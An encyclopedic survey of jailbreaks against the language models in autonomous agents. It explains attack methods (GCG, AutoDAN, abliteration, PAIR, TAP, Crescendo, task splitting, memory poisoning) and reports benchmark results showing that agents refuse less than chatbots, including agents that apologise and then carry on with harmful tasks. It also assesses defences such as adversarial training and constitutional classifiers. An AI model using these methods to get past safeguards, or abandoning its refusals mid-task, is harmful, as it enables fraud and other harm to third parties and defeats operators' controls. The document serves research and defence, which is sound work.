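# Jailbreaking the language model inside autonomous AI agents

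## What a jailbreak of an agent's model is, and how the attacks work

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. An autonomous agent runs a language model in a loop to plan, call tools such as a browser or a payment system, read the results and decide the next step. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes the model break its safety rules, whether the developer trained those rules into it or an operator configured them later. A jailbroken chatbot produces harmful text, but a jailbroken agent can also make a payment, delete a file or message a third party, because other software carries out the commands its model writes.

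Take an agent that settles supplier invoices for a company. It opens the mailbox, reads an invoice, compares it with the ledger, calls the payment tool, reads the confirmation, writes a note to its memory and turns to the next invoice. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes such loops as running over thousands of steps in some cases, with the agent accumulating state as it goes. The full record of a run, from the first plan to the final reply, is its trajectory. Because each result feeds into later decisions, every component and every hand-over between components is a possible target, as Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, point out. ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a kind of survey common in computer security.)

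Most of the safety rules are in the model itself. After a model is trained on a large amount of text, developers train it further on examples and preference ratings that favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. This refusal training works well against plain requests. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) gave 972 harmful prompts to recent models with publicly downloadable weights, and Google's Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of them. But the training only makes the model very likely to refuse a harmful request, and an attacker attempting a jailbreak looks for conditions that make a refusal unlikely again.

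### The survey's account

The book-length survey *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides threats to an agent into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Intrinsic threats exploit weaknesses in the agent's own parts, which are the language model (the "brain", in the survey's terms) and the modules for perception and action. Extrinsic threats arise from the agent's interactions with memory stores, other agents and the environment. Chapter 18 of the survey's first version covers threats to the brain and discusses jailbreaks first, before prompt injection, hallucination and poisoned training data. In practice, the two categories overlap. A poisoned memory entry counts as extrinsic, but it does its damage by entering the model's input, and the result depends on whether the model follows it.

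The survey attributes jailbreaks to a tension between helpfulness and safety. Models are trained to follow instructions, and attackers can exploit this by making a harmful request look legitimate enough that the model complies. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, give the same root cause and add that more capable models can also follow malicious instructions more effectively. This explanation fits persuasion and role-play better than it fits ciphers and translation into rarely used languages, which seem to work because refusal training concentrated on ordinary prose and didn't cover the disguised forms.

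Bang Liu and colleagues also state the problem mathematically. A model writes a reply y of m tokens (words or pieces of words) to an input x, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

An alignment reward, R⋆(y | x, A), measures how closely the reply keeps to a set of safety or ethical guidelines A. The attacker replaces x with an altered input x̃ and wants the reply with the lowest reward:

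y⋆ = argmin R⋆(y | x̃, A), taken over all replies y

Since the attacker controls only the input, the task becomes a search for the x̃ that makes y⋆ as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the loss

L(x̃) = −log p(y⋆ | x̃)

Suppose the attacker wants the reply to open with two particular tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.01. The opening then has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the loss, with natural logarithms, is 9.2. If an altered input raises both probabilities to 0.7, the opening has probability 0.49 and the loss falls to 0.71. The loss is useful because it changes before the model's behaviour does. If it falls from 9.2 to 6, the model may still refuse, but the attacker can see that the search is making progress.

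In practice, nobody knows y⋆ in advance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *AutoDAN* that fixing the "right" harmful answer to each question is impractical, so attackers usually aim for an opening that agrees to help and expect the rest to follow. It doesn't always do so. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an attack of this kind on two Qwen2.5 models, which gave compliant answers, but about Marvel characters and fitness tips. Conversely, Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks by hand and found that about a fifth began with refusing, defensive or educational wording but then supplied the harmful content.

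### From one text to a whole run

The formula has a larger gap for agents because it scores a single text. The gap is clearest in robots. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes models that refuse a command in words but still output the harmful plan in executable form. A score based on the words would count these responses as safe. The reverse also happens. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the 2024 study behind POEX, an attack on robot-controlling models, found that many jailbreaks produce harmful-looking plans that never become harmful actions, because the plans call functions that do not exist, contain logical errors or require movements the robot cannot make.

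The survey's loss extends naturally to a trajectory. Let aₜ be what the model outputs at step t (a plan, a tool call, a memory entry or a reply), let oₜ be what comes back, and let hₜ be everything that happened before. A trajectory τ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ) then has probability

p(τ | x̃) = the product over all steps t of p(aₜ | x̃, hₜ) · q(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

where q describes how tools and surroundings respond. If H is the set of trajectories in which a forbidden harm occurs, the attacker minimises

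L(x̃) = −log Σ p(τ | x̃), summed over all τ in H

The target is now a set of outcomes instead of a single text, and the final reply is only one of many terms. Suppose the invoice agent receives a fraudulent task of four steps, goes along with each with probability 0.9, and the tools respond as expected. It completes all four steps with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. But if the money leaves at step two, the probability of harm is 0.9² = 0.81, whether or not the agent stops at step three and ends with a refusal. More steps give the model more chances to stop, but it can only prevent the harm by stopping before the damage is done. The terms in q also matter, because an attacker who can write to a web page or document that the agent reads can influence oₜ without talking to the agent.

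### Jailbreak and prompt injection

That last route is prompt injection, in which the agent reads content with hidden instructions that redirect it from its user's task. Researchers disagree on how jailbreaks and prompt injection relate. Luo and Han follow the security organisation OWASP in treating a jailbreak as one form of prompt injection. Bang Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by how they work, saying that jailbreaks bypass safety guidelines, while injections exploit the model's inability to tell the original context from instructions someone added to it.

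Mia and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from injections by outcome, which is easier to apply to a trajectory. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent and so causes forbidden output, reasoning, storage, tool use or execution. For example, if hidden text in an invoice makes the agent process that invoice ahead of the others, the agent is doing something its user did not ask for but has broken no safety rule, so this is an injection but not a jailbreak. If the hidden text makes the agent send payroll records to an outside address, which the operator has explicitly forbidden, the attack is both an injection and a jailbreak. A user who directly persuades the agent to commit fraud has jailbroken it without an injection.

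Under this rule, the payroll case counts as a jailbreak only if someone wrote the prohibition down, so the same hidden text can be a jailbreak at one company and only an injection at another. That is probably the right result for measuring whether safety rules hold, though it makes little difference to the company that lost its records.

### Attacks with access to the model's internals

Mia and colleagues catalogue 116 jailbreak attacks and sort them first by the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its weights, activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) or gradients (how much a small change would raise or lower the loss).

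The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and adjusts the string to lower the loss. There are too many possible strings to try them all. GCG instead uses gradients to pick out promising token replacements, keeps those that reduce the loss and repeats (*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, 2026). One suffix can work for many different requests, which makes it a candidate for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a system's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. Suffixes found on one model can also work on others, including proprietary ones (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026). They usually look like gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can catch them.

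AutoDAN, by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, addresses that weakness by starting from readable jailbreak prompts that people wrote by hand and improving them with a genetic algorithm. In each round, it scores every prompt by the same loss as GCG, keeps the best, swaps sentences between others, and has a language model reword some of them. It needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to its output, but not gradients. The resulting prompts read like ordinary prose, so they pass the filter that stops GCG.

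Other white-box attacks change the model instead of the prompt. According to Young, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that in 13 chat models, a single direction in the internal activations largely governs refusal. They found this direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it made models refuse, and removing it suppressed refusals. "Abliteration" makes the removal permanent by editing the weights, which takes little computing power and no retraining on harmful examples.

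Young tested whether newer models resist such editing better than older ones and found that it depends on the model. One method cut Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 89.3% to 0.6%, while its predecessor still refused 26.6% after the same treatment. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B resisted better than the older Qwen model, still refusing 14.0% after the most effective edit, compared with 3.9%. The results for these larger models come from one run per method, and repeated runs on smaller models varied by about nine percentage points. A model that stops refusing is also not necessarily competent at the tasks it no longer refuses. Young cites an earlier study in which an intervention of this type raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

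This is still the most important attack on open-weight models. It happens once, before any conversation starts, and leaves no suspicious message for a filter to find. Whoever runs an agent on such a model also controls the surrounding software and can leave out any outside check.

### Attacks through the front door

Black-box attacks use only the model's inputs and outputs. Many use a second language model to write the attacks. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a request, reads the target's refusal and rewrites the request to get around it, while a scorer judges the progress. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, develops several rewrites at once, drops the weak ones and creates new variations of the rest. These methods need an attacker model that won't refuse the task. *ADVERSA* (2026) lost three attack turns against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because its attacker refused. Franco avoided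 this problem by using open-weight attacker models whose refusals had been edited out, so the white-box method in the previous section also helps attack models whose weights outsiders can't access.

Gradual-pressure attacks spread the harmful request over a conversation. Crescendo, the standard example, starts with innocuous topics and steers towards the harmful one. Each turn looks harmless by itself, so a filter that checks single messages has little to detect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that Crescendo's success rate was above 70% in the original study. There is little evidence on recent models. *ADVERSA* ran five conversations against each of three models and jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 once each. Three of the four successes came in the first round, before pressure could build up.

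Attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts are especially well suited to agents, which already divide tasks into steps. The methods that Mia and colleagues list include Jigsaw Puzzles, which breaks up a harmful query and has the model reassemble it, and STAC, which chains tool calls into a harmful sequence. The invoice agent routinely registers suppliers, updates bank details and approves payments, but an attacker can combine these steps to commit fraud. In the trajectory formula, each p(aₜ | x̃, hₜ) stays close to 1 because each step looks harmless on its own.

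White-box and black-box attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model, and one method can count as both. Bang Liu and colleagues list AutoDAN and POEX under both headings. Each needs a model's internals to compose its prompts, but the finished prompt is just text. An attacker can prepare it on an open model and send it to a closed one, though it is less likely to work if the two differ much. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes an attack with access to output probabilities, but not gradients, as grey-box. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), RoboPAIR, a version of PAIR for robots, was tested on targets at all three levels of access: a self-driving model with open internals, a wheeled vehicle with a partly known design and a commercial robot dog. An attacker's options against a given agent therefore depend more on what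 its operator exposes than on the name of the method.

### How the methods fare in 2026

Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, so developers have had time to train against them. Mia and colleagues ran nine of the methods on an agent with no added defence, whose replies came from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They used 50 harmful requests and reported the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the system gives harmful help.

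| Attack | Principle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | breeds readable prompts by mutation | 76% |
| CodeChameleon | recasts the request as an encrypted coding task | 62% |
| DeepInception | nests the request in layers of fiction | 42% |
| TAP | attacker model searches a tree of rewrites | 40% |
| Cipher | encodes the request | 40% |
| PAIR | attacker model refines one request | 22% |
| Jailbroken | hand-written prompts that set helpfulness against safety | 22% |
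| ICA | shows the model examples of compliance | 2% |
| GCG | gradient-guided suffix | 0% |
| Average | | 34% |

Plain harmful requests, from a different prompt set, succeeded against the same model only 2.51% of the time. A model's good behaviour when asked directly is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under attack. The individual rates are rough, since with 50 requests a measured 40% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 54%. They also score only the final reply. The same researchers separately examined what the agent did during its run, using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks.

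GCG's score of zero should be read with particular care, because other tests found that the attack had some effect. On the same Llama model, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* measured an average harmfulness of 0.28 under a GCG suffix, on a scale from 0 to 1. Luo and Han got a 40% success rate on the related Llama 3 with suffixes prepared on another model, counting a request as a success if any of several attempts worked. A success rate also depends on how the attack is configured. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that several configurations of PAIR together succeeded on more requests than the best single configuration.

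The decline is easier to see across models. In tests by Luo and Han, GCG's success rate fell from 100% on Vicuna, an early open chat model, to 2% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025. Repeating the plain request worked on Claude 5% of the time, so GCG's suffix did worse than no attack. TAP's success rate fell from 75% to 17%, compared with 9% for repeating the plain request with the same number of queries. A model that resisted one attack could still be vulnerable to another. An attack that disguises the request inside a structured format reached 60% on the same Claude model.

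Franco provides the best figures for models close to the present frontier. Franco attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play, which Franco tried only on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, succeeded on at most 0.2%. Rewriting a request once in persuasive terms, with no feedback from the target, worked on 3.0% of requests for Opus 4.8, 0.4% for Fable 5 and 7.6% for Fable 5.1. The newest model was therefore the easiest to persuade, though it faced a different attacker model, which may account for part of the gap.

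Fable 5's lead under TAP comes mostly from attempts that got no answer. It answered only 56% of the attempts across TAP and persuasion, and among answered TAP attempts, the success rates against the three models were similar, at 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. These rates are far below those of 2023, but an attacker can choose the request and try again, and most successes came within the first one or two rewrites.

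Franco tested the models as chatbots, without tools. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites the one comparable figure for a model whose output is a plan of action: in a 2026 test, RoboPAIR succeeded 81% of the time against Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with no additional defence in place. The gap between 81% and 9% makes low rates in chat weak evidence about agents, though it does not measure the effect of putting a model in a robot, because the requests and the judging also differed.

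## Experiments on what changes when the model can act

To test whether tools weaken a model's refusals, researchers have to give the same model the same request both as a chatbot and as an agent. Several teams did this in 2024 and 2025, and most found that the agent refused less often. The size of the difference varied widely, even between studies of the same model.

### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (2025), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, describes the benchmark that Mia and colleagues used to look inside an agent's run. The benchmark first appeared in October 2024 and has 110 explicitly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Varying how much detail a request gives and whether it names the first tool to call brings the total to 440. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order for a fake passport.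 The tools are imitations that return prepared results, so no email goes out.

Each task has its own checklist, with items such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. Partial completion earns partial credit, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. Unlike an attack success rate, the resulting harm score falls both when the agent refuses and when it does the task badly. To tell the two apart, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless version of every task and separately scored the runs in which the agent did not refuse.

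They tested 15 models, first with direct requests and then with a single universal jailbreak. The jailbreak came from earlier work on chatbots and needed only minor changes. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Harm score, direct | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, direct | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
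| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 6.6% | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% |

Mistral's model rarely refused harmful tasks even without a jailbreak, while Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more often with one than without. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from one attempt per task. In a separate test with more random output, taking the best of five attempts raised the average harm score from 70.7% to 83.7% for GPT-4o and from 65.1% to 79.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

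The jailbroken agents also stayed competent. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse under the jailbreak, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks, close to its 82.0% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o's corresponding scores were 84.2% and 89.9%. But the tasks are fairly easy, so these results provide little evidence about whether a jailbreak would make an agent worse at a long, difficult operation. A low harm score can also result from incompetence rather than refusal. Llama-3.1-405B scored only 38.6% on the harmless tasks, partly because models in its family often failed to write valid tool calls.

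All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Princeton University's *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard listed only six models in November 2025, and the newest was OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, with a harm score of 13.9%. The AgentHarm scores are best treated as historical because neither source covers any model from 2025 or 2026.

### The same model in chat and as an agent

To compare agents with chatbots directly, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their tasks as questions that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rates fell to 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent, a much wider gap. Claude 3 Haiku was the only exception, refusing more often as an agent than in chat under the jailbreak. All the rates are multiples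 of 1/44, which suggests 44 scored tasks, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap on direct requests is probably a difference of three tasks.

Browser agents showed a much larger gap. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 harmful behaviours, each in a chat version and a browser version. If the chat version asks for a scam email, for example, the browser version tells the agent to write it to a particular person in a webmail page. The agents ran on OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, and worked mostly on imitation websites. With direct requests, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the behaviours in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Kumar and colleagues then tried four kinds of attack on the behaviours that the agent had refused. The agent attempted all 100 behaviours under at least one of the five approaches, counting the direct request. Rewriting the requests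 by hand, one of the four attacks, was enough to raise the total from 74% to 98%.

GPT-4o was the worst of the eight models in that test. As a browser agent, Claude 3 Opus attempted 11% of the behaviours when asked directly and 41% under the combined attacks. Only GPT-4o and its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, exceeded 25% on direct requests. The rates count attempts, whether or not the agent achieved the harm.

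Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, also measured completed harm. They used the same framework and version of GPT-4o, but only ten requests, each run three times. The chatbot refused every time. The agent went ahead without any refusal in 46.7% of runs and completed the harmful task in 33.3%. It clearly refused in 10% of runs on real websites, compared with 53.3% on imitation sites, but completed the harmful task on real websites in only one of 30 runs. Chiang and colleagues think the real pages were too complicated for it. A more capable agent might manage them, so the low completion rate is little reassurance about current models.

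These three comparisons all include the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old:

| Agent | What the rate counts | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm's imitation tools | requests not refused | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Browser, 10 requests | runs with no refusal | 0% | 46.7% |
| Browser, 100 behaviours | harm attempted | 12% | 74% |

The gap is in the same direction in every row but ranges from 23 to 62 percentage points. How much a model loses when it is used as an agent therefore depends heavily on the tasks, the surrounding software and the definition of success.

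Coding agents have been tested with a wider set of models. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered seven models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025. On average, an agent's attack success rate was 1.6 times that of its underlying model. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious coding prompts, the underlying models were tested with plain prompts. The smaller rise makes sense because a chatbot can already write malicious code but can't click through a website.

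Saha and colleagues also checked whether the malicious programs worked. Starting from an empty folder, the agents complied with 61% of requests, and 27% of requests produced a program that ran from start to finish. When the folder already held a partly written malicious program in one file, the average success rate was about 71%. When the program was spread over several files and missing one function, the average was about 75%, and 32% of cases produced runnable attack code. These higher rates do not measure the effect of tools alone, because the attacker had also supplied most of the program.

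Giving a model tools sometimes makes it harder to jailbreak. *AJAR* (2026) compared attacks on a model with and without tools. The success rate of Crescendo, the gradual-pressure attack, fell from 91% to 78% when the target had tools. The suggested reason is that tool calls interrupt the conversation Crescendo relies on. The success rate of ActorAttack, which does more of its preparation at the start, rose from 51% to 56%.

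### Robots and agents that talk to other agents

The three robots in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* refused harmful commands when asked directly, unlike GPT-4o in the browser. The RoboPAIR attack overcame those refusals, often with a 100% success rate, and several simpler attacks did similarly well. The wheeled vehicle used GPT-4o as its planner, and the robot dog, Unitree's Go2, ran on GPT-3.5, which was already outdated in 2024. The self-driving model, Nvidia's Dolphins, produced dangerous driving plans for seven recorded video clips, so no car moved. The experiment had no chat baseline, so it cannot show whether controlling a robot made these models easier to jailbreak. It was the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use. The 2026 test of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is better evidence about current robots.

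An attacker may also be another program. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) gave one model, the operator, control of simulated workspace, banking, travel and messaging accounts. A smaller model with no tools of its own tried to talk the operator into actions it would normally refuse. The simulation recorded whether the forbidden tool calls took place, so no one had to judge whether a reply was harmful. After training against the operator, the smaller model succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% without that training.

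The choice of tasks exaggerates this contrast, because Nellessen and Kachman selected 41 test tasks on which the untrained adversary had succeeded at most 6% of the time. The operator was also a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-32B. Against the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trained adversary succeeded 56.0% of the time and an untrained one with a plain statement of the goal 40.7%. The trained adversary succeeded at most 1% of the time against GPT-5 Nano and Llama 4 Maverick, and never against Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku is the oldest of these models, so newer models are not always more resistant. However, the adversary had trained only against Qwen, and one trained against Haiku might do better.

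### Where in a run the harm appears

*TRACE* (Zeng, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack of the same name, which targets an agent's planning, on models that include the most recent in any of these experiments. It reports near-perfect success on one benchmark against the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, running models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks far better in Franco's chat tests, but the attacks and tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to tools.

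Mia and colleagues ran TRACE on a much weaker agent and had GPT-5-mini judge its plans, tool use and final replies separately. GPT-5-mini found unsafe planning in 26.0% of cases without an attack and 91.5% under TRACE. Yet the share of tasks with a harmful final reply fell from 13.5% to 11.5%, so anyone who checked only the replies would have concluded that TRACE had failed.

The reply rates are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would mean they differ by only one task, seven against six, and are best treated as equal. The rise in unsafe planning is far too large to dismiss in the same way, but there is no sign that the worse plans led to worse actions. Unsafe tool use fell from 75.0% before any attack to 68.4% under TRACE.

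In the default set-up, one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose the tools and another, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the final reply, so any mismatch between what the agent did and what it told the user may partly reflect differences between the two models. The tasks are also labelled "AgentHarm-chat", which suggests they are the chat versions that need no tools. Repeating the experiment with a single strong model on AgentHarm's full tool tasks would be much more informative.

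Mia and colleagues also tested MINJA, which plants harmful entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. The agent retrieved the planted entries every time, but harmful final replies rose only from seven tasks to nine. The judge rated 93.2% of memory content unsafe, which mainly confirms that the planted material was present. Even without an attack, the judge rated 94.1% of the agent's search queries unsafe, perhaps because a search about a harmful request tends to repeat its wording.

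### Why agents refuse less often

An agent's ability to act increases the damage from a successful jailbreak, but it doesn't make the jailbreak more likely. It can even help the defender. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that jailbroken models often begin a harmful answer, then recover and refuse. A chatbot may have already given away the harmful information by then, whereas an agent that stops halfway may leave the task unfinished.

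Andriushchenko and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both suggest that models refuse less often as agents because refusal training has concentrated on chat and carries over poorly to agents. Kumar and colleagues tested two simpler explanations by giving the chat models tools and, separately, by putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each harmful request. Neither change made much difference by itself, except that the long page made Gemini 1.5 Pro comply more often. The training explanation remains plausible, but nobody in these studies trained a model on agent refusals to see whether that closed the gap.

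Chiang and colleagues added the parts of an agent to a chatbot one by one. Clear refusals fell from 100% to 93.3% when the user's goal also appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. They fell to 73.3% when the model also had to choose its actions one at a time, and to 53.3% when it received a running record of its actions and the pages it had visited. Refusals fell only half as much when the model planned the whole sequence in advance as when it chose one action at a time. This supports the idea that a model is worse at recognising a harmful task when it sees the task in pieces. With 30 runs per version, though, the two ways of planning differed by only three runs.

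There is less evidence that persistent memory and communication between agents increase harm. MINJA's planted memories changed few replies. Some jailbreaks can spread from one agent to the next, but Mia and colleagues note that these depend on assumptions such as agents meeting in random pairs. The firmest result here is from Nellessen and Kachman, whose adversary caused forbidden tool calls through conversation alone.

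The agents' logs suggest another cause. A chatbot's refusal normally ends the exchange, but an agent's software may prompt the model for its next action even after a refusal. Kumar and colleagues found agents that apologised several times and then carried on with the task. Saha and colleagues found that coding agents reversed their initial refusals during later planning and tool use.

More steps help the defender only if each step looks suspicious. Suppose a harmful task takes ten steps, the model has a 20% chance of refusing at each one, and any refusal ends the run. The agent then finishes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of runs. If the attacker splits the task into ten steps so ordinary that the chance of refusal at each one falls to 1%, the agent finishes 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of runs.

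The 11% figure also assumes that a refusal ends the run. If the software asks once more after a refusal, and the second answer is independent of the first, the chance that the model refuses twice at a step is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The agent then finishes 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of runs. In practice, a model that has just refused is probably more likely to refuse again, which would put the figure between 11% and 66%.

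## Tests of the defences

Bang Liu and colleagues list six kinds of protection against jailbreaks. Developers can filter the model's input, monitor its output, have several models debate a response, restrict the output to a fixed grammar that allows only approved kinds of command, monitor the system as a whole, or train the model on attacks (adversarial training). In current systems, most of these measures belong to one of three layers: the model's own safety training, separate safeguard classifiers that check text or internal states, and fixed rules about which tool calls the surrounding software will carry out.

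A filter that blocks everything would stop every attack, so the attack success rate is not enough to judge a defence. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures the delay and memory a defence adds and the share of harmless queries it blocks.

Layered defences protect less when the layers fail on the same attacks. If a model complied with 10% of attacks and a classifier missed 5%, only 0.5% would get past both, provided the failures were independent. They may not be, especially if developers trained both on similar examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains the model's refusals for biology separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike.

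### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI used adversarial training on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by having other models write attacks and training Astra to respond safely to them. OpenAI took half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise particular attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the progress, because OpenAI built its jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models.

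SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

OpenAI has also started training on simulated agent tasks, many built from real cybersecurity-related traffic, in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. Kumar and colleagues suspected that this kind of training was missing. OpenAI reports that Astra avoids harmful actions better than its predecessor, but so much else changed between the two models that the improvement can't be credited to this training alone.

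### Classifiers around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, the best documented so far, which are built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, but explaining how to scale up production of a restricted chemical is not. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques to them, and a model prompted with descriptions of known attacks generates new ones.

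Sharma and colleagues used this material, along with a large pool of harmless text, to train two classifiers. The input classifier judges the whole prompt. The output classifier updates its score after every token, estimating whether the complete response will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the response off. To cover a new danger, developers can rewrite the rules and generate new training data.

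Anthropic tested an early version with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, but none of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

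One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. An agent could make a complete tool call in that many tokens, whereas a chat model would produce only part of an answer.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty prompts to see what each layer contributed. A model with no safety training gave harmful help on about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unprotected model no longer gave the forbidden information.

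The early version was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the bounty hunters had attacked only the early version, so the evidence that the defence resists human experts came from a different system than the evidence that it is practical to use.

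Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people attack a system that needed little enough computation to be practical to deploy. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which judges each response together with the request, because some disguised answers look harmless on their own. To reduce computation, they added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

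| System | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

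A vulnerability counted as serious if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

The evidence is much stronger for the savings than for the gain in security. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is also limited evidence that none exists. Bounty hunters found none in the version with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

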